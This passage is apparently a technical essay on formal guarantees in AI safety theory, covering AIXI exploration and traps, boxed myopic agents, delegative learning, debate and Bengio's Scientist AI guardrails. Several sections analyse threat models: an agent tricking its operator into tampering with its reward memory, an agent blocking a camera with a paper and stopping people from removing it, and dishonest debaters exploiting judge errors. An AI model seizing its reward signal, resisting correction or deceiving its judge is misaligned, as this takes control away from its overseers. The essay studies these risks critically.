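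$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

on the histories that the policy itself produces. In the strong version, the gap goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, its average over time does, and optimality in mean requires this of the expected gap.

Both values start from the same history, so past mistakes don't count. Suppose a robot drives off a cliff on its first day, and no policy can earn any reward from the bottom. The gap is then zero, and the robot is acting optimally. Regret would count the fall, because it compares the robot with a policy that acts optimally from the beginning. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration software for agents of this kind, concludes that asymptotic optimality isn't a particularly good measure in general environments.

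### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak version in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and his proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Such an agent explores only as long as it expects exploration to increase its reward.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The gamble gives 0 until it unlocks at some unknown time, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the gamble never unlocking and 25% to it unlocking at the first step, and spreads the remaining 25% over all later steps. Rewards lose 10% of their weight with each step of delay.

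At the start, trying the gamble once has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. Suppose the agent gambles at step 100 and gets no reward. It is now 99% sure that the gamble will never give a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The safe action reveals nothing about the gamble, so the agent's beliefs stay the same and it never tries again. If the gamble unlocks at step 1,000, the agent gets 0.5 per step forever when it could have had 1.

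*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) fixes this by adding exploration. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for that environment over an effective horizon, which is long enough to contain nearly all the weight of the discounted future, and then draws again. In the example, a few thousand steps after the failed gamble, each draw has about a 1% chance of picking an environment in which the gamble has already unlocked, so the agent eventually gambles again and learns whether it has.

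Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the probability that the agent is more than $\varepsilon$ short of optimal eventually falls below $\delta$. They compare this to a PAC guarantee without a convergence rate, and think a rate is probably impossible for such large classes. They also prove that average regret goes to zero, but only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

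### Exploration in a world with traps

Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must try everything it can infinitely often, even when mistakes can be permanent. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions, such as jumping off a high ledge, only five times, although it has endless opportunities. Now imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth jump and gives the maximum reward forever after it. This environment is also computable, and the agent's experience is the same in both. In the second environment, the agent repeatedly passes up the chance to get maximum reward forever, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

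The argument assumes that the real environment offers no future with near-maximal rewards forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. If each try has at least a probability $p$ of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, this bound is 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.005% after 10,000. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed at some point or loses every recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world normally has such opportunities. They also prove a similar result for weak asymptotic optimality.

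Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely but could never rule it out without trying, and an asymptotically optimal agent has to try. AIXI's decision to stop exploring looks sensible by comparison, as they also say.

This is a strong objection to asymptotic optimality as a design goal, but the theorem is also a limit result and gives no estimate of when destruction would occur. It also depends on the size of the class, since an agent whose hypotheses exclude worlds where the sixth jump leads to paradise has no reason to jump. Incapacitation can also be harmless, and Cohen and colleagues note that the word doesn't suit a chess program that can't destroy itself. If developers confined an agent well enough, it would satisfy the theorem without any disaster.

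An alternative agent, called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more about the world or the mentor. Because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, the amount it can learn is also finite, and the probability of handing over goes to zero. In the limit, its value is at least the mentor's.

They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of $-30$ at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee averaged more reward than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

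The theorem about Mentee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current situation. If Mentee is already in a trap, it does as well as the mentor because the mentor would start in the same trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that the agent could still destroy itself by generalizing wrongly when it acts on its own.

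### An asymptotically unambitious agent

A guarantee can also concern an agent's incentives. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, start from the worry that a capable reward maximizer would take power from people to gain control of its own reward. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It chooses actions to maximize reward within the current episode only, and opening the door ends the episode. Its rewards for that episode are therefore fixed before its actions can affect the outside world, so gaining power there cannot increase them.

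The agent has to learn where its reward comes from, and its experience fits more than one account. In one, reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is the number stored in a memory cell in the computer, which someone outside might later tamper with. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both accounts predict the data equally well. An agent that planned using the second account might try to trick the operator into setting off such tampering after leaving the room.

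Cohen and colleagues therefore penalize world-models that need a lot of memory during an episode. A model with $\ell$ cells of memory gets a prior weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, with $\beta$ below 1. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model with a dangerous incentive needs more memory than the true one, because it has to track the outside world as well as the room. Under this assumption they prove that

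$$\lim_{\beta\to0} P\big(\text{from some episode on, the agent always plans with a benign model}\big) = 1.$$

A model is benign if an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent caused during that episode. The theorem doesn't specify the episode from which the agent plans only with benign models, and before then it may plan with a dangerous one.

The theorem involves two limits that conflict at finite times. If an accurate model of the room needs a million cells, the penalty reduces that model's prior weight by a million bits when $\beta$ is 1/2, and by about ten million when $\beta$ is 1/1,000. A heavier penalty makes dangerous models less likely in the long run, but it also favors small, inaccurate models early on, and the memory assumption covers only accurate ones. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that anyone could run BoMAI, since it would have to simulate the whole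 world along with many alternatives. They hope its design features will carry over to practical systems, with new proofs where needed.

### Cosmic rays and the demand for certainty

Soon afterwards, Cohen asked in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* whether anyone could prove more than eventual safety. Cohen argued that even an agent that learns people's values correctly must be able to learn almost any set of values, so some finite sequence of bit flips caused by cosmic rays would convince it that everyone is better off dead. It therefore can't be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

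The argument doesn't apply in the limit, because the share of bits that cosmic rays flip converges to a tiny constant by the law of large numbers, and a competent learner can allow for it. The gap between the two guarantees may be negligible in practice. If the fatal sequence needs 1,000 particular bits to flip, each independently with probability one in a billion, the chance is $10^{-9000}$. The argument then rules out a guarantee that holds with probability exactly 1, but not one that holds with probability $1-10^{-9000}$.

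The commenter who suggested PAC bounds objected to the post's title on these grounds, arguing that the post shows only that nobody has yet proved more than asymptotic safety. The commenter expected better guarantees for Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, but probably not for general environments.

Finite MDPs without traps do have useful rates. Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret that grows like $\sqrt{DSAT}$ after $T$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a diameter $D$, which is the worst-case time to get from one state to another. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 100, the formula gives a regret of $10^9$ over $10^{12}$ steps, or 0.001 per step, ignoring a constant factor. But a trap makes the diameter infinite, because no policy leads out of it. Restricting the environment to a finite MDP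 therefore isn't enough to get a useful rate when mistakes are irreversible.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Vanessa Kosoy replied to the post that her own approach is safe "not just asymptotically". Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, sets out that approach and uses a small example to show why an agent needs help. In one environment, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 at every step and action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking a reward of 0 forever, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

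Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The proof assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. Since $\epsilon$ can be small, the advisor can act suboptimally most of the time, as long as it avoids the destructive actions.

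The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each a pair of an environment and an advisor policy. It draws one from its posterior and follows the best policy for it over a stretch of time, as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. The agent also drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, which risks dropping the true one.

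In the discussion of his post, Cohen asked whether the safety came from acting only where the agent had already seen a human do the same. Kosoy answered that it doesn't need to see the exact state again, because it can generalize through its hypotheses. For this reason the bound scales with the number of hypotheses and not with the number of states:

$$\text{regret} < C\left[N^6\ln N\left(\tfrac1\epsilon + |\mathcal A|\right)(\bar{\mathfrak t}+1)\,(1-\gamma)\right]^{1/4}$$

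Here regret lies between 0 and 1, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\bar{\mathfrak t}$ measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, so a planning horizon 10,000 times longer requires about ten times as many delegations.

This regret is measured from the beginning, so falling into a trap counts in full. However, with $C=1$, ten actions, $\epsilon=0.01$, $\bar{\mathfrak t}=10$ and two hypotheses, the bound falls below 0.1 only once the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, exceeds about 540 million steps. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon must exceed about $5.6\times10^{19}$ steps. Part of this increase comes from requiring a guarantee for every hypothesis. If a bound on the average regret over the 100 hypotheses is enough, the required horizon drops to about $5.6\times10^{11}$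 steps. Kosoy's algorithm also has to be tuned to $\gamma$ in advance, so as $\gamma$ goes to 1, the theorem describes a series of different agents, each more patient and more cautious than the last, rather than one agent that improves over time.

The assumption about the advisor may be harder to meet than the one about the horizon. Kosoy notes that an aligned AI might have to stop unaligned ones, which a human advisor could not do alone, so an advisor who never loses long-term value may not exist. She has extended the approach to advisors who have a small probability of losing long-term value. In the same discussion, she argued that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, which would make the assumptions roughly true in ordinary life. Her argument is plausible for an assistant that books travel, but less plausible for a system built to intervene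 in a crisis.

Later work drops the finite list of hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help forever or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the rate of asking can go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. The extension assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states.

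With this transfer, the regret bound grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the dimension of the state space. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes $10^6$ steps when $n = 2$ and $10^{22}$ when $n = 10$. Regret is measured against the mentor, so the agent inherits any catastrophes the mentor would cause.

### When no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano instead sets irreversible mistakes aside. In his post *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. He argues that alignment then reduces to specifying a good objective.

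The argument uses online learning, in which a learner makes decisions one at a time and updates as it goes. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Let $y_t$ be its actual output and $y^*_t$ the aligned one. Then

$$U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t),$$

because both sides describe the same course of events, with the system's actual choices up to step $t$ and aligned choices afterwards. If we add up the losses $U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)$ over all steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the sum is the total utility lost by using this system and not an aligned one. A learner that does well on each decision, judged by $U_t$, therefore does well overall.

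Regret bounds for online learning hold for any sequence of inputs, so the argument doesn't need new situations to resemble old ones. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while and then adapts. Christiano's target is a total loss of order

$$\rho\,k\sqrt T,$$

where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost and $k$ is the delay, counted in decisions, before new data affect the system. With $\rho=k=1$ and a constant of 1, a million decisions can cost 1,000. That is an average regret of 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 total failures.

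If the system sorts customer emails and each failure wastes a minute, the bound allows a loss of about 17 hours of work over a million emails, which is tolerable. If each decision is a drug dose and each failure kills a patient, the same bound allows 1,000 deaths. If a single failure can destroy everything at stake, the bound is vacuous because it allows 1,000 times the largest possible loss. The average is 0.1% in all three cases, and only $\rho$ differs. The failures can also come in a row, for example after a sudden change in the inputs.

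The guarantee also requires training to continue for as long as the system is in use, since a bound for a learner that keeps updating doesn't cover a model that developers train once and then freeze. The $\sqrt T$ bound for gradient descent further requires a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl with no separate valleys, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano concedes this, but he expects a similar bound to hold relative to the best model that gradient descent can find, and says that the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this. This is a reasonable conjecture about training, supported by evidence other than the theorem.

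Christiano divides alignment into the low-stakes case and the handling of catastrophes, and starts with the low-stakes case because he can define it. He doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes. He also warns that even if each decision has low stakes and every big change takes thousands of small steps, things could still go badly wrong if people can't understand the steps. The objective would have to account for this, but people can't compute the true $U_t$, which may depend on facts that emerge only years later.

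### From convergence to reward-seeking

Convergence theorems also appear in arguments that AI will be dangerous. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from reward, keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which yields reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

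where $\alpha$ is a step size. In 1992, Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. It is tempting to conclude that training by reward produces systems that seek reward, and that they will seize control of the reward signal if that pays best.

This step fails because the theorem assumes that the algorithm tries every action in every state infinitely often, that there are finitely many states, and that step sizes shrink suitably. Suppose an agent can seize its reward signal only through a particular sequence of 20 actions, each chosen from ten options. If it picks a random action 10% of the time and otherwise follows habits that lead elsewhere, it takes each required action with probability 1%, and the whole sequence with probability $10^{-40}$. It finds the sequence in the limit, but almost certainly not within a trillion attempts.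 Leike and colleagues remark that only the simplest applications satisfy assumptions of this kind. An environment with traps can't satisfy them without resets, since an agent that enters a trap never returns to the other states. Kosoy points out that algorithms with this kind of random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2022 to the conclusion itself. He argued that reward is a signal in the training algorithm that strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that trained systems don't aim at reward by default. A robot rewarded for collecting trash may acquire a habit of doing so without any concept of reward. If it never pressed its own reward button during training, nothing has strengthened the habit of pressing it.

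Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne defend the worry without relying on Q-learning's convergence, in a paper that Cohen discusses in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. They imagine a magic box that displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's data fit both the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward is the number the camera sees. These hypotheses predict different rewards if someone holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. An agent that plans for reward has a reason to run this test and, if the piece of paper raises its reward, a reason to stop people from taking it away.

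Such an agent is designed to seek reward. Cohen describes a reinforcement learner as a program that learns how its actions lead to future rewards and then selects actions to maximize them. Whether the agent would run the test depends on how much it discounts future rewards. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a 1% chance of doubling the reward didn't make up for one lost step. At 0.999, the lost step subtracts about 0.0005 from the expected discounted reward and the chance adds about 0.005, so the agent would run the test.

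Turner's objection applies to systems without such a built-in planner, such as a language model trained with reward. Its developers supply the rewards during training, and the finished model has no explicit step that maximizes them. Training might still produce a network that plans for reward, possibly without ever visiting the relevant states, because networks generalize in ways that a table can't. The failed premise therefore removes one argument for reward-seeking but doesn't rule it out. To settle the question, researchers would need evidence about what trained networks learn.

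## Guarantees that assume unlimited computing power

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI take account of everything that follows from their hypotheses, however long a computer would need to work it out. Other guarantees in alignment research also let computation grow without limit. They describe a reasoner that can think forever, debaters who play perfectly, or a network trained until it matches an exact posterior. A developer can rely only on the parts of such a guarantee that still hold when computation is limited.

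### Probabilities for unproved statements

Probability theory itself assumes unlimited computation. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a Bayesian to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before anyone has calculated the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard that a computer can meet. The short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents it as a partial solution.

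In their setup, a slow deductive process proves more theorems each day, and the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language such as arithmetic. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Traders buy and sell shares at the posted prices. Each trader is a program that runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps it takes on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

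A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process has proved the sentence, the trader makes 50 cents a day without risk. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

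Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner exists by constructing one. The construction is easy for a single trader. The trader's orders must depend continuously on the prices, so if it buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between. On day $n$, the market maker searches for prices at which the trader's order can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, which keeps the total gain below \$1.

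The algorithm covers every trader by numbering them and merging them into one firm. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, and the version whose losses are capped at $b$ dollars gets weight $2^{-k-b}$. With these weights, the firm cannot lose more than \$2. If any trader exploited the prices, the firm would too, but the market maker holds the firm's gain below \$1, so no trader can exploit them.

### How soon the prices become good

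The criterion implies many attractive properties. For example, suppose an efficient program lists one provable sentence a day, and the proofs are extremely long. The price of each day's sentence approaches \$1, often long before its proof appears, because otherwise a trader could profit repeatedly by buying every listed sentence. The criterion also constrains prices for facts that look random. If no efficient trader can predict late digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share on every digit and make an average of 10 cents per share.

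Both properties hold in the limit. If we replace all of a logical inductor's prices with 42 cents until day $10^{15}$, it is still a logical inductor, because changing finitely many days changes a trader's winnings by only a finite amount. The estimator that returned 42 on every realistic dataset had the same defect.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that no program can compute, for every provable sentence and every $\varepsilon$, a day after which the sentence's price stays above $1-\varepsilon$. Such a program would let us decide whether any sentence is provable. We could search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which the price is lower than the program allows for a provable sentence. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence never approaches 1. But no algorithm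 can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computer programs. The result is about all sentences at once, so it doesn't rule out known rates for narrower families, such as statements about programs with a time limit.

The construction also contains a finite guarantee. If we keep track of the constants in the proof, trader $k$ with loss limit $b$ can gain at most

$$3\cdot 2^{k+b} \text{ dollars.}$$

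For $k=100$ and $b=1$ this is about $7.6\times10^{30}$ dollars, which is still a meaningful limit on a trader that reinvests. If the trader stakes nearly all its money on sentences priced at 50 cents that later turn out to be true, it roughly doubles its money each time, so it can do this only about a hundred times. Like the bound for Solomonoff's predictor, this limits the number of bad predictions but not when they occur. Here the trader also has to wait for each proof before it can bet the money again, so the market can stay wrong for as long as the deductive process takes.

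If the list of traders runs through programs in order of length, a 100-bit program comes somewhere around position $2^{100}$ and can't trade until that day. Weighting traders by program length, as Solomonoff did with his hypotheses, avoids the worst of this delay. The daily computation is prohibitive either way, because the market maker tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every way of assigning true or false to the sentences in play. With 300 sentences, there are about $2\times10^{90}$ such assignments.

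The post *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* objects that convergence is pointwise and not uniform, so no single day is late enough for all sentences. It also compares the algorithm to a program that writes every possible string of characters in arbitrary order. One reply was that the order needn't be arbitrary, because short trading programs should be more useful than long ones for the usual reasons of simplicity. Another was that asymptotic results are worth studying before they are practical, with Solomonoff induction as the precedent. That is a fair defense of the research, but it gives no reason to expect good prices from a particular system on a particular day.

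One way to get a bounded version is to shrink the class of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues note that limiting traders to, say, $n^2$ steps would give a faster but less capable inductor, and that if the algorithm stops adding traders after the first $N$, those $N$ still cannot exploit it. *Bounded oracle induction* rebuilds the algorithm around a bounded reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. This removes the distinction between the program that designs a trade and the trade itself. Running the algorithm still requires computing the oracle's answers, which is a fixed-point problem like the search for market prices.

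### Debate between perfect players

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge believes. The hope is that people can judge arguments about questions they couldn't answer alone. *AI safety via debate* (2018) supports this with a theorem that treats the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. Such a judge can answer only questions with a fast solution on its own, but if two debaters play optimally for polynomially many rounds, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

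Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts 100 moves, with ten options per move. The game can unfold in $10^{100}$ ways, far too many to check. In a debate, Alice claims that the first player can force a win, Bob denies it, and they play the game. The judge only has to see who won. Alice wins if her claim is true and she plays perfectly, and Bob can beat her if it is false.

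In the theorem, the judge's task is therefore easy because the debaters do the hard search. Alice may have to search most of those $10^{100}$ courses to find the winning move. If neither debater can do this, the more skilled debater may win whichever answer is correct, so the result is weak evidence about the original question.

Perfect play also becomes dangerous if the judge can make mistakes. Suppose Alice is right but has only one winning reply at each turn. Bob chooses 50 of the moves, so he can steer the game to any of $10^{50}$ endings. If the judge misjudges one ending in a million at random, about $10^{44}$ endings give Bob an undeserved win, and with unlimited computing power he will find one. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the judge always applies the rule correctly.

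*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE/poly with $O(\log n)$ queries to the debate transcript, where $n$ is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is slightly larger than PSPACE because it also allows a short hint that depends only on $n$. For a million-bit input, the logarithm is about 20. If the judge gets each query wrong 1% of the time and every answer matters, 20 queries produce at least one error in 18% of debates. If the constant hidden in the $O$ is 10, the judge makes 200 queries, and 87% of debates contain an error.

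### Honest debaters with limited computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the computation required of the honest debater. In its protocols, the debater with the correct answer has a winning strategy that runs within a stated time limit, and gets a higher expected payoff than the opponent. In the simplest case, the honest debater only has to carry out a computation of a billion steps and record each one. An opponent who disputes the result has to point to a step, and the judge checks only that step.

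This is much closer to a finite system than optimal play is, but it covers fewer questions. Nayebi objects that it leaves out tasks that have an efficient solution but no human-checkable transcript of reasonable length, and that it still needs a correct and unbiased judge. For example, a network might recognize a disease in a scan without any written derivation that a doctor could check line by line. Nayebi also points out that IP = PSPACE, a theorem about checking a single all-powerful prover, fails when the checker consults human judgment as a black box. This matters less for the board-game argument, which has two opposed debaters and works without looking inside the judge.

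A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into 100 plausible subclaims, at least one of which must be false, although neither side can tell which. If exactly one is false, an honest opponent who has to guess picks it 1% of the time. After five levels of such splits, the opponent's chance of following the error to the bottom is one in ten billion. The judge can't just reject long arguments, because correct ones may look the same.

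Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to deal with this. A prover divides the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability instead of naming the false one. Under certain assumptions, the honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent. The main assumption is stability, roughly meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent steps, all of them necessary, is not stable. If each step has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of 90%, but if each step has a probability of 99%, the conclusion's probability is only 37%.

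A winning strategy that takes little compute to run may still be hard to find through training. In a 2025 sketch of a safety case based on debate, Marie Buhl and three co-authors therefore add several claims that the mathematics doesn't prove. Training must have made the system good at the debate game, and good play must imply mostly honest answers. The system must not become much less honest after deployment, and its uses must tolerate some errors. Each claim needs experimental evidence. For instance, a system that deliberately avoids exploring its best arguments during training could appear to have converged when it hadn't.

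### From a Bayesian oracle to a trained Predictor

An alternative to debate is to have a single predictor estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and to block the action if that probability is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives bounds for an idealized version of this guardrail, assuming it has an exact posterior over theories of the world and that one of those theories is true.

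The argument starts from the fact that data from the true theory seldom make it look bad. If the true theory has prior weight $w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior weight never falls below $\delta w$, however many observations arrive. The predicted probability of harm, $q$, is an average over theories, and the true theory contributes at least $\delta w$ times the true probability $h$. Hence

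$$h \le \frac{q}{\delta w}.$$

With $w$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, the true probability of harm is at most 10,000 times the predicted one, so a guardrail that blocks every action with a predicted probability of harm above one in a million keeps the true probability below 1%. This holds for any amount of data. But if the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and $w$ is $2^{-100}$, the guardrail's threshold must be about $8\times10^{-35}$, which would block practically every action. With enough data, the true theory's weight normally approaches 1 and the guardrail can be less strict, but consistency gives the user no way to know when that has happened.

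The bound also needs the exact average over all theories, which nobody can compute. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes training a neural network to approximate this average directly, so that it would answer questions about the world without listing the theories. Bengio and colleagues develop the proposal into a formal design, Scientist AI, and ask what one can prove about the trained network, which they call the Predictor.

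The design is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating the people whose text it learns from. A preprocessing step rewrites most sources as reports of what someone said, so that "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain website made this claim on a certain date. The truth of the claim is then a separate, unobserved variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. Direct measurements and proven statements enter as facts. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this step but don't supply an algorithm.

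### Accuracy and safety in the limit

Write $Q_t$ for the Predictor after $t$ training steps and $P_n$ for the exact posterior given $n$ observations. The accuracy argument assumes that for some sequence $\delta_t$ that shrinks to zero, the share of deployment questions on which

$$|Q_t - P_n| > \delta_t$$

also goes to zero as $t$ grows. The proposition from the first section, that the Predictor is eventually rarely confident where the posterior is not, follows directly, because large differences between the two become rare by assumption.

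Almost all the difficulty is in the assumption that a trained network approaches the posterior. The posterior gives probability 1 to every deductive consequence of its data, including theorems with proofs too long for anyone to find. Logical induction was designed for reasoners who can't do this, and even a logical inductor has no computable bound on how long its probability for each sentence takes to converge. The assumption is weaker than requiring an exact match, because it allows errors on a shrinking share of questions. But a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the posterior even approximately, and gradient descent may stop improving before it gets close.

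Their appendix derives a safety result in the same limit. The Predictor runs behind a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would, by the Predictor's own estimate, raise the log-odds of some specified harm by $\alpha$ or more. (For a probability $p$, the log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.) Let $a(Q)$ be the increase in the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment of a guarded Predictor $Q$, compared with never answering. If the exact posterior would itself be safe behind this guardrail, so that $a(P_n)\le A_{\text{safe}}$ for a tolerance that the designers choose, then

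$$\lim_{t\to\infty} a(Q_t) = a(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}.$$

The condition on the posterior is restrictive because the effects of individually acceptable releases can add up. A thousand answers that each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 raise them by 10 in total, which increases its probability from one in a million to about 2%. Agreement on most questions may also not be enough to support the conclusion, since one rare question can decide whether a disaster happens. The limiting result also doesn't establish whether training produces dangerous Predictors along the way, which matters to anyone who stops at a finite step.

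### A bound for every training step

The safety theorem from the first section addresses that worry, because its bound of $C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$ holds at every step. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if $a(Q)$ exceeds $A_{\text{safe}}$, and it groups Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which is zero only for the exact posterior. Let $\nu_0$ be the distribution of Predictors at random initialization and $\nu_t$ the distribution after $t$ steps, over everything random in training. For a band $B$, $\nu_0(\text{dangerous}\mid B)$ is the dangerous share of the randomly initialized Predictors whose loss falls in $B$. The two factors are

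$$R_{\text{shell}} = \sup_B\, \nu_0(\text{dangerous}\mid B)$$

and a constant $C_{\text{bad}}$ such that, for every step $t$ and every band $B$,

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}\mid B) \le C_{\text{bad}}\;\nu_0(\text{dangerous}\mid B).$$

The proof splits the probability of a dangerous Predictor across the bands and applies the two definitions in turn:

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B \nu_t(\text{dangerous}\mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}\sum_B \nu_t(B) = C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}.$$

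The last step holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. The proof never uses convergence, the rewriting of sources or the ban on training for consequences, so it would also apply to a procedure that deliberately searched for dangerous Predictors. If the smallest dangerous share across the bands is $r$, then $C_{\text{bad}}=1/r$ always satisfies the definition, and the resulting bound is at least 1.

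So how much the bound guarantees depends entirely on the size of the factors. Even if $R_{\text{shell}}$ is $10^{-12}$, a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of $10^{10}$ gives a bound of 1%. Nobody has measured either factor for a real system.

The product can also be much larger than the true probability, because it combines the largest dangerous share with the largest increase even when they come from different bands. Suppose one band has a dangerous share of $10^{-6}$ that training does not change, and another has a share of $10^{-12}$ that training multiplies by a million. The true probability is at most $10^{-6}$, but the product is 1. A refined version in the appendix treats each band separately.

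### Why the factors might be small

Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because they consider only harms that require many coordinated misjudgments. They model the errors of the Predictors in one band as vectors of equal length pointing in random directions in $d$ dimensions. A dangerous Predictor has an unusually large share of its squared error in the $m$ dimensions that matter for the harm. If 10,000 out of a million dimensions matter, the typical share is 1%, and their bound on the fraction of Predictors with a share of at least 2% is about $10^{-850}$.

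That tiny number depends on errors having no preferred direction. If errors tend to fall on questions about harm, so that the typical share is already 2%, around half the Predictors in the band qualify. Data on unprecedented disasters are scarce, so larger errors on those questions would be unsurprising. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that the rarity can disappear if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss is flat.

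Low loss gives some protection against dangerous Predictors. Suppose questions about harm make up 1% of the training objective, and every dangerous Predictor has a loss of 1 on all of them. Its total loss is then at least 0.01, so bands below 0.01 contain no dangerous Predictors. But if a Predictor can be dangerous while being wrong on only 10,000 out of a trillion equally weighted questions about harm, the minimum loss drops to $10^{-10}$, and a finite run may never get below that.

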